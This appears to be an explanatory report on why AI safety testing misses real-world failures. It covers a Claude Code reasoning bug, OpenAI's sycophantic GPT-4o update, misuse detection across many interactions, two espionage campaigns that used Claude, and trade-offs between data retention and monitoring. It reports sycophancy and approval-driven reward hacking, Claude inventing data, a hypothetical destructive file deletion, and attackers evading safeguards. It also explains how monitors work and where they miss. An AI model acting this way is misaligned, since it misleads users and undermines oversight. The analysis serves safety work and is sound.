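The deleted reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. On 26 March Anthropic changed this for sessions idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, when the user returned, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, it dropped all but the most recent block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster,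 because the altered requests no longer matched the stored copies that make repeated calls cheap.

The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and a change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. A tester who thought of the right test could still have found the bug without real users, by leaving sessions idle for an hour in several set-ups and then checking what the software sent to the API over the next few turns.

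On 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Testing the shipped configuration with the broader set from the start would have been enough to catch this problem. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

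Stella Laurenzo, working outside Anthropic, also found evidence of a decline when she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm every claim in her audit. Her work suggests that a heavy user with good records can detect a change in one channel without seeing the provider's logs.

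### Safety tests on another layer

The 2026 changes did not affect the API, so a developer who measured refusals through the API on 15 April and again on 17 April could not have detected any effect of the new length limits in Claude Code. Anthropic's main harmlessness results for Opus 5 have the same limitation, since they come from the API and claude.ai, neither of which has Claude Code's system prompt, its tools or its way of handling old reasoning.

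Anthropic's account includes no safety scores for the faulty versions of Claude Code, so the quality faults could have made it either less safe or safer. Suppose an agent works out early in a session that a folder called "old" contains the only copy of a firm's invoices. If the user then takes a long lunch break, the caching bug could remove that conclusion, and the agent might delete the folder. Lower reasoning effort, however, might have made the agent safer, since OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's persistence at high effort contributed to its harmful actions as a coding agent. System-prompt changes can also cause safety failures, as xAI's did with its chatbot Grok on X.

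A developer can guard against this by rerunning a small set of safety tests through each finished product after every change. That would be slower and more expensive than testing the API once, but an API result is weak evidence about a product that adds so much of its own software.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In OpenAI's April 2025 failure, by contrast, the fault was in the model itself. The company had retrained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's default personality, and released the new version over 24 and 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

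OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people who had the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts who try each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users responded well in the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

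By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other early signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the problem.

This case suggests that live monitoring may not make up for weak tests. The A/B test was a form of live monitoring, with real users and the real product, and its results were misleading.

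### How approval can reward a fault

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

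An invented example shows how this can happen. Daniel wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant and has stopped speaking to his sister because she objected. A candid reply about the risks scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

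flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

These are equal when *w*, the weight on approval, is one third. Training favours the candid reply below that weight and the flattering one above it. OpenAI has not published its real weights. The example also shows why testing the changes separately can be misleading, since two changes that each leave *w* below one third may together push it above.

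An A/B test based on ratings is poor protection against this, because it measures the same approval the training rewarded. If the training works, users in the test will give more thumbs-up, whether or not the replies are good for them. The expert testers' unease was better evidence because nobody had trained the model to satisfy them.

Ratings also come too early. Daniel presses thumbs-up a few seconds after reading the reply, but he may not find out for a year whether the restaurant has failed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

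User feedback was still essential to finding the faults in Claude, because people complain about forgotten instructions and stray Thai words. But many people enjoy flattery, and someone whose delusion the model has confirmed may not realise that anything went wrong. A developer should therefore trust a rise in approval less than a rise in complaints, especially if the model was trained partly to win approval.

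A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the update. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process did not include sycophancy tests. As with calculator hacking, OpenAI needed a test for that particular behaviour, not a different configuration.

Later evidence suggests that such tests can work. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published the results of more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and simulated users in a mental-health crisis. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models. A few dozen simulated conversations would reveal a failure as common as it was in those three older models.

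However, Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API, because ChatGPT no longer offers it, and nothing indicates that Transluce tested the withdrawn April update. It also had years of hindsight and anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that a year earlier it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and had not made such use a primary focus. Real use was important for discovering what to test, even though testers could then measure it with simulated users.

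### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which gives the estimates below of how many of its users showed signs of serious distress. It also estimates how much replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards declined in live traffic between the 15 August version of GPT-5 and an updated one. The last column gives the equivalent decline on OpenAI's test sets of difficult conversations, calculated from the published scores.

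| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | Decline in poor replies, live traffic | Decline in poor replies, test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 94% |

For every 100 million weekly users, these shares amount to 70,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 150,000 in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The share of users for suicide counts only explicit signs, but the share of messages also counts implicit ones.

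The main weakness is that small detection errors can greatly distort estimates of rare problems. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. A developer who simply counted the flags would report 0.16%, more than double the true figure.

If the developer knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the estimate with

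*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *q* is the share of users flagged, *s* the share of real cases that the detector finds and *f* the share of other users that it wrongly flags. In the example this gives the right answer, 0.07%. But if the developer believed that *f* was 0.05% instead of 0.1%, it would get 0.13%. OpenAI acknowledges that its detector produces false positives and that its estimates may change materially, but does not give the detector's error rates in the post.

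The estimates also don't show how much harm ChatGPT caused. A user who shows signs of suicidal intent may have had that intent before opening the app, and the conversation may have helped, done nothing or made things worse. The figures cover only ChatGPT, so they can't be applied to a companion app that uses the same model through the API and attracts lonelier people.

OpenAI measured its improvements both on test sets and in live traffic. On the test set about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%, so poor replies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The estimated decline in live traffic was 65%. Testing also overstated the improvement for emotional attachment, but came close to the live estimate for suicide. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the tests, so there is no reason to expect an exact match, but a developer with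 only the test scores would have overestimated two of the three improvements. Clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, which limits how precise any of these percentages can be.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer prevalence estimates. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) instead describes a safeguard for danger that emerges over several conversations. A model writes short *safety summaries* of earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time if a later request raises a serious concern. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

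Users in OpenAI's internal testing had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This is good evidence that the summaries don't make ordinary chats worse. It also suggests that a preference-based A/B test would not have revealed that the safeguard was missing.

OpenAI's other recent work in this area also uses invented conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test set, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 28.3% of the set's 1,215 synthetic conversations are emergencies. That proportion suits a test of crisis responses but is far higher than in real use. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations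 about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Neither result could be used to update the October 2025 estimates.

Outsiders have little data to check such claims, and Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, largely blames the companies' deliberate secrecy. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with their APIs. Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from banners pointing users to sources of help. By contrast, claude.ai did much better than the API in Anthropic's child-safety results for Opus 5, so a developer can't assume that an advantage in one area will carry over to another.

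Outside testers may also have trouble reproducing the product that real users get. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, created more than a dozen accounts to test ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began releasing in August 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that, in these tests, alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI objected that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours, and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced any. If that is right, a thorough test would need both new accounts and accounts that are weeks old, and parents may not get a timely alert when a teenager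 first mentions suicide.

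## Misuse that shows only across many interactions

When someone uses a chatbot to defraud strangers, the provider usually has to find the misuse in its own records. Users complain about bad answers, but a fraudster has no reason to complain, and the victims may never learn that a model was involved. The misuse is hard to find because many of the requests would be acceptable from someone else.

### From one request to a group of accounts

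The fastest check is a filter that evaluates one request or reply at a time, such as Anthropic's classifiers for spam and malware. Such a filter does not take the same person's earlier requests into account.

*Cross-interaction detection* means looking for misuse across many requests, sessions or accounts. A provider might have a model summarise each session and then everything an account did in a week. The provider can also compare accounts that seem to be working together, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it used Clio to find a spam network. Staff then read some of the original exchanges, decide whether the account broke the rules, and warn or ban its owner if it did.

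According to Anthropic's page *Threat Intelligence*, the team that investigates misuse of Claude draws on detection tools and enforcement staff, as well as leads from outside the company, which come from intelligence partners and public sources. The team also tries to work out who is behind the activity. A provider that keeps no records can't do any of the work that comes after the filter.

### Four hundred harmless tasks

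A *click farm* produces fake clicks on advertisements, which advertisers then pay for. Anthropic had this kind of fraud in mind when it released Claude's computer-use feature in October 2024. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the monitoring system that Anthropic built for the feature.

Suppose a firm called Brightpath Testing gives Claude 400 tasks over a weekend. A typical task is "Open this page, click the banner at the top and tell me whether the link works." The page is about greenhouse heaters. Claude clicks the banner, a shop's website loads, and Claude reports that the link works. A filter should let this task through, because real website testers ask for the same thing.

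In the first stage of *hierarchical summarisation*, a model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language. In this example, it might state that the user asked to have a banner link checked and that the shop's page loaded.

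The second stage gives a model hundreds of these summaries at once, typically from one user. The model describes the account's different kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. For Brightpath, it might report that 396 of the 400 tasks clicked paid advertisements on the same six websites, often the same advertisement many times, and that no task recorded a fault. The model also assigns a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews the account.

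The reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. She would probably clear the account if the sample contained a list of broken links and a comparison of two browsers. If it contained only more clicks on working advertisements, she might look for other accounts that visit the same six websites. At £0.40 a click, Brightpath's 396 clicks cost advertisers about £158. Twelve such accounts would cost them about £1,900 in a weekend.

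As with the spam network, a test of single tasks before release would miss the fraud, which lies in the repetition and the purpose.

Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries with the original interactions. Staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm, and 98% complete enough. At the same accuracy rate, about 16 of Brightpath's 400 summaries would be too inaccurate. That wouldn't matter much if the errors were scattered, but it would if the summariser always left out the same thing, such as the fact that the banners were paid advertisements.

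The evidence about whole accounts is weaker. The reviewers checked the original exchanges only if they agreed that the account's summary suggested a violation. This would tend to undercount missed cases, because an account with a misleadingly innocent summary would have stayed out of the comparison. Sumers and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed cases against the reviewers' judgments, but they don't publish the figures.

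The system detected attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, although its instructions hadn't listed them. Excluding activity by known testers, the most harmful use that Sumers and colleagues had seen by February 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a consumer app has a million accounts, of which 100 run click farms. A detector flags 95% of those 100 and 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 click farms and 9,999 innocent accounts, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts run click farms.

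The share of alarms that are correct is called *precision*:

precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the share of accounts that are abusive, *s* the share of abusive accounts that the detector flags, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags. In the example, precision is 0.94%. Raising *s* from 95% to 100% would increase it only to 0.99%, whereas halving *f* would nearly double it. For rare abuse, a provider with too many alarms should therefore work on the false ones first.

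Checking all 10,094 flagged accounts by hand would take about 5,000 hours at half an hour each. Suppose a model first summarises each account, and this step keeps 90% of the click farms and 1% of the innocent accounts. Staff would then have about 186 accounts to check, which would take 93 hours, and 46% of those accounts would be click farms.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because many of the innocent accounts that the detector flagged would belong to genuine website testers, whose summaries may look suspicious too. If the second step kept 20% of the innocent accounts instead of 1%, staff would have about 2,000 of them to check and precision would be only 4%.

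Evidence can also build up over many requests. Suppose each of Brightpath's requests is 1.1 times as likely to come from a click farm as from an innocent account. One request barely changes the initial odds of a click farm, which are 1 to 9,999. If the requests were independent, a hundred of them would multiply the odds by 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and make a click farm more likely than not. But they aren't independent, since a tester who checks one banner will probably check a hundred. The lack of any fault reports is therefore better evidence than the number of clicks.

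False alarms can also hide differences between channels. The table shows the same detector applied to the app and to an invented API with fewer accounts.

| | Consumer app | API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Click farms | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 499 |
| Share of accounts flagged | 1.01% | 1.19% |
| Precision | 0.94% | 16% |

Click farms are 20 times as common on the API, but the detector flags nearly the same share of accounts in both channels because most of its alarms are false. A provider that compared only alarms would miss almost the whole difference, so it needs to compare confirmed cases or correct for the false alarms.

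### Two espionage operations

Anthropic has published accounts of two espionage operations that used Claude against dozens of organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes an account of GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI.

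| | GTG-1002 | GTG-10007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel | Claude Code | Undisclosed |
| Targets | About 30 organisations | About 50 organisations |
| Duration | Start undisclosed; Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days | Undisclosed, but apparently at least a month |
| What triggered detection | The "sustained nature of the attack" | Undisclosed |
| What Anthropic stopped | The group's use of the accounts it identified | The group's use of the accounts it identified |
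| Harm already done | A handful of successful intrusions | Theft of student data and citizen records; access to a retailer's live systems |

GTG-1002 is a clear case for detecting misuse across interactions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, in small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so a filter on single requests had little to detect. Anthropic describes the activity as "sustained" but doesn't explain the term, which could refer to the number of requests, their speed or the repeated attention to the same targets.

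Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified in December 2025 that the group had got past the company's safeguards and detection systems before Anthropic caught it. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Banning the accounts also didn't undo the intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks, and a ban from Claude would not remove those teams. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports Anthropic's claim as saying the attack was ultimately prevented, which is too generous.

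In a blog post about the case, Anthropic notes that its evaluations had shown Claude's cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but the company was still struck by how quickly attackers were using such capabilities at scale. Testers can measure whether a model could carry out an intrusion on a practice network, but not whether a particular group has started using it for real ones. Refusing every kind of task the group requests would also deny help to legitimate security staff, who need it for many of the same tasks.

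The GTG-10007 case also involved several activities. Its members ran intrusions, researched vulnerabilities in security products and collected intelligence, using shared tools and records that carried over between sessions. An investigator who saw only the vulnerability research might reasonably have taken it for a security company's work. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

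The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls the September publication the company's most detailed account of misuse. That account gives too little detail about GTG-10007 to show whether monitoring worked on any channel, or on which one. Anthropic states that the group confined its hands-on intrusions to victims in China, although the group had retrieved citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Both could be true if automated software retrieved the records, but Anthropic doesn't explain this.

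### What outsiders couldn't check

Security researchers quickly objected that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise* for GTG-1002. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these traces, defenders can't tell whether the campaign also reached them.

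The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist who complained that Anthropic had also left out which tools the attackers used, what information they took and who was at risk. It contrasts this with the security firm Volexity, which published indicators in its report on another group that apparently used language models.

This criticism seems right but limited. Indicators would have helped possible victims and given outsiders some independent evidence of the campaign. But they wouldn't confirm that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, because that estimate depends on records that only Anthropic holds. An outside auditor would need access to those records to check it. Murray is also wary of the implication that the attack worked reliably, given how often such tools fail, and Anthropic itself reports that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes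 invented data.

Anthropic's blog post originally claimed that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers could not have discovered the mistake from the published evidence.

The Stack quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has commercial and political interests, but those interests aren't evidence that the campaign didn't happen. The company says it notified authorities and, where appropriate, affected organisations, so at least some outsiders could contradict its account.

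Anthropic published no indicators for GTG-10007, though in September 2026 it published them for several other operations, including one by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion.

### Half the evidence on another platform

OpenAI has found similar patterns through monitoring. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) presents seven named operations, including romance scams, fake legal services and covert political campaigns. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reports that the operations involved both ChatGPT and API access, and that OpenAI banned accounts.

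In one operation, the main ChatGPT account generated a batch of comments, and six accounts on X posted matching text. To a visitor to X, the posts would have looked like six people agreeing with one another. OpenAI could see one customer asking for short comments, which might have been for an advertisement or a novel. Matching the generated comments to the posts made the deception much clearer.

This evidence is easier to check than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 because the posts appeared in public. Readers still have to trust OpenAI about what the ChatGPT account generated.

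A provider may also have only part of an operator's exchanges with AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operator may use different companies' models at different stages. Each company's records could then look fairly innocent, and a ban by one might only move the work to another.

### Why published cases give no rate of misuse

It is tempting to count the published cases in each channel and conclude that the one with the most is the most dangerous. But the number of published cases depends on three things:

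published cases = real operations × share detected × share published.

Suppose an API has 40 malicious operations in a year. The provider detects half of them and publishes half of those, so readers learn of 10. An enterprise product has 400, but the provider detects only 5% and publishes a tenth of those, so readers learn of 2. The API appears to have five times as many malicious operations as the enterprise product, when it has a tenth as many.

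Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and describes them as the most notable and novel activity it has found. The same caution applies to its broader claims, such as its report that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This is good evidence that the practice has spread, but it doesn't show how common the practice is among attackers Anthropic never investigated.

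Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional cyber safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but fewer users or undetected misuse could also explain the result.

Even a confirmed case may be hard to assign to a channel or a customer. In spring 2026, one hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. A summary of one such account would mix the customer's work with the attacker's, and a count of misuse by customer type would include the attacker's activity under the customer's type.

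Outside tips reveal some of the misuse a provider misses. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators behind All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Wagner Group. One such case shows that Anthropic's own detection is incomplete, but more cases could be used to estimate how much it misses. If outsiders independently discovered 20 operations and Anthropic already knew about 5 of them, its detection rate would be roughly 25%. If it had found 60 operations in all, the true total would be around 240.

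That calculation assumes that outsiders are as likely to find operations the provider doesn't know about as ones it does. This is doubtful, because an operation careless enough for one party to notice is probably easier for the other to notice too, which would make the detection rate look too high. Outsiders are also much more likely to find propaganda, which has to reach the public, than espionage.

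A provider could measure detection more directly by having staff imitate malicious campaigns, with fake targets, in each of its channels. If it detected 40 of 50 campaigns in the consumer app and 15 of 50 through the API, its estimated detection rates would be 80% and 30%. The investigators shouldn't know which accounts are part of the exercise. The results would apply only to the kinds of campaign that staff had thought to imitate.

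## Enterprise traffic the provider does not keep

A provider can look for misuse across many requests only if somebody keeps a record of them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist that the provider keep no record. In 2026 this put Anthropic in conflict with some of its business customers. By November both Anthropic and OpenAI had settled on similar arrangements, in which the customer can store the record and software searches it without showing it to the provider's staff.

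### What OpenAI keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps an *abuse monitoring log* of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the log to protect its services or other people. The log can contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI can approve some customers for more privacy and later withdraw part of it. In the table, ZDR stands for zero data retention, and Private Safety Processing is software that looks for misuse across stored requests.

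| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses stay for monitoring | Human review at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | Possible |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Nowhere | No |
| ZDR | Nowhere | No |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
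| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | Possible for flagged content |

None of these arrangements stops OpenAI from keeping an uploaded image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material.

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR remove the same content from the log, but they differ in what OpenAI stores to make its features work. Under ZDR, OpenAI ignores any request to save a response for later, whereas customers under Modified Abuse Monitoring can use features that save responses. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps files uploaded and conversations saved through ineligible features until the customer deletes them.

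Customers can choose a different data retention setting for each project. An insurer might put medical claims under zero data retention and leave its marketing team on ordinary logs. OpenAI could then review how the insurer writes advertisements but not how it handles claims. Mistakes plausibly do the most harm in the work that customers most want to keep private.

OpenAI decides whether Private Retention or Safety Retention applies to a customer. After written notice, it can make a model ineligible for Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content but lets only software examine it. Safety Retention also allows staff to read flagged content, and OpenAI can impose it only if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

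The rules also make monitoring uneven between countries. Customers can pay OpenAI to store their content in a chosen region, which OpenAI calls *data residency*. Nine of the ten regions are outside the United States, and customers can use those nine only under one of the restricted arrangements. Most of the nine require Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, while Europe also accepts Private Retention or Safety Retention.

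Suppose 10% of API traffic comes from South Korea, 60% of that uses Korean data residency under zero data retention (ZDR), and the provider logs everything else. South Korea would then account for 4 of every 94 logged requests, or 4.3%. A safety team that sampled test prompts from the logs would get fewer than half as many Korean ones as it would by sampling all traffic.

### Anthropic's thirty-day rule

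Anthropic had also offered zero data retention to business customers, but it was reconsidering its rules by spring 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists an internal report, complete by 2 April, on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

The new rule took effect on 9 June. It required all prompts and responses for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and any later models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* calls these "covered models". The rule did not affect consumers or businesses without zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

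Anthropic gave two kinds of attack as reasons for storing conversations. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. In espionage or data extortion, the larger pattern may appear only when software compares many requests. Anthropic promised that its staff couldn't read the stored conversations by default. If its systems flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they did.

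Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Anthropic's prediction that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also foresaw a real risk to its business if competitors didn't follow. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the rule remained unpopular even after Anthropic exempted its latest Opus model.

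Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why many customers who accepted the security argument still couldn't use the models. A company that lets another vendor store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some firms also strictly limit who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to review anything suspicious.

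CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* claims that storing proprietary data violates the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. This is too broad, since the GDPR lets companies use outside firms to store personal data under certain conditions, but the practical obstacles were still serious.

On 19 August, OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by previewing Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described it as a way to keep offering zero data retention while checking for misuse across interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing it with early customers. OpenAI also planned a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers customers to one.

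Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September after consulting more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval doesn't show that the design suits smaller firms.

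Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under ZDR. The public beta opened on 23 November, so some customers could use these models for nearly three months without the retention that Anthropic had considered necessary in June. Anthropic may have judged that large, established companies were unlikely to attack anyone. That would be reasonable, but attackers could still steal such companies' credentials, a danger Anthropic emphasised in the September announcement.

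### One alert in each system

Suppose a thief copies an API key from an engineer's laptop at a drug company and uses it to send 60 requests over six days. He asks what an error message from a hospital's remote-login software means, asks for help with a script that lists user accounts, and asks how to compress a large folder. The company's IT staff might ask for any of these things, so a filter that checks each request separately would let them through.

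If the thief had used Fable 5 directly through Anthropic's API under the June rule, Anthropic would have stored all 60 requests. Its software could have compared them and flagged the account. A reviewer could then have read the transcripts, noticed the hospital's name and called Norvane.

With EFS or Private Safety Processing, the alert takes a different route.

| | EFS | Private Safety Processing |
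| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the content stays | Norvane's cloud account | Norvane's infrastructure, or OpenAI's |
| Who controls the keys | Norvane | Norvane |
| What scans the content | Anthropic's monitoring software, which the cloud provider runs in some channels | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What reaches Norvane | A report with the type of harm and the numbers of the flagged transcripts | The full alert |
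| What reaches the developer | An alert or metadata without the content | The type of activity and its severity |

Under EFS, the record of each request goes to Norvane's storage. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that this record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data but doesn't explain whether each scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. Norvane must keep the data for 30 days, as under the June rule.

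If a scan detects a possible attack, the software creates a *Safety Case*. The case contains no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, and Norvane's security team can load it into the system it uses for other alarms. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as harm categories, the case's status and the identifiers of flagged transcripts. The team then reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

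It is unclear how Norvane's team would read the sealed records. Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the customer's staff can't read them directly. For ordinary traffic, the team could look up the same requests in Norvane's application logs. But the thief called Claude from his own computer, so Norvane's software may have no copy. Unless Anthropic provides a way to open the sealed records, Norvane would know that something was wrong but couldn't read what the thief asked. It could still cancel the key, the most urgent step, but it might never learn that it should warn a hospital.

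Published accounts also differ on whether Anthropic receives alerts. In September, Anthropic wrote that flags would go "directly to the customer" and didn't mention a copy for itself. In November, its head of frontier safeguards, Jon Turow, told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert but wouldn't have access to the related data. Abdullahi also reports that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata. The November accounts are more specific and describe a system that customers can use, so Anthropic probably does receive some notice. The September wording is compatible with this, but could easily be read to mean that only the customer would be alerted.

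The notice matters because the customer might do nothing. Metz reports that the customer can decide how to respond. This leaves open what happens if Norvane ignores the Safety Case, or if the person at Norvane who receives it is the attacker.

Private Safety Processing gives the developer a clearer role. OpenAI learns that the account's activity looks like a serious cyberattack, for example, but doesn't get the prompts or responses. It can use this information to decide whether to restrict the account. Norvane receives the full alert, can investigate in its own systems, and can share content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

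This arrangement could make false alarms hard to resolve. If the 60 requests came from a security firm that Norvane had hired to test its defences, OpenAI might have to decide whether to suspend the drug company's account based only on a category and a severity rating. Norvane could explain, but its best evidence would be the content it had paid to keep private.

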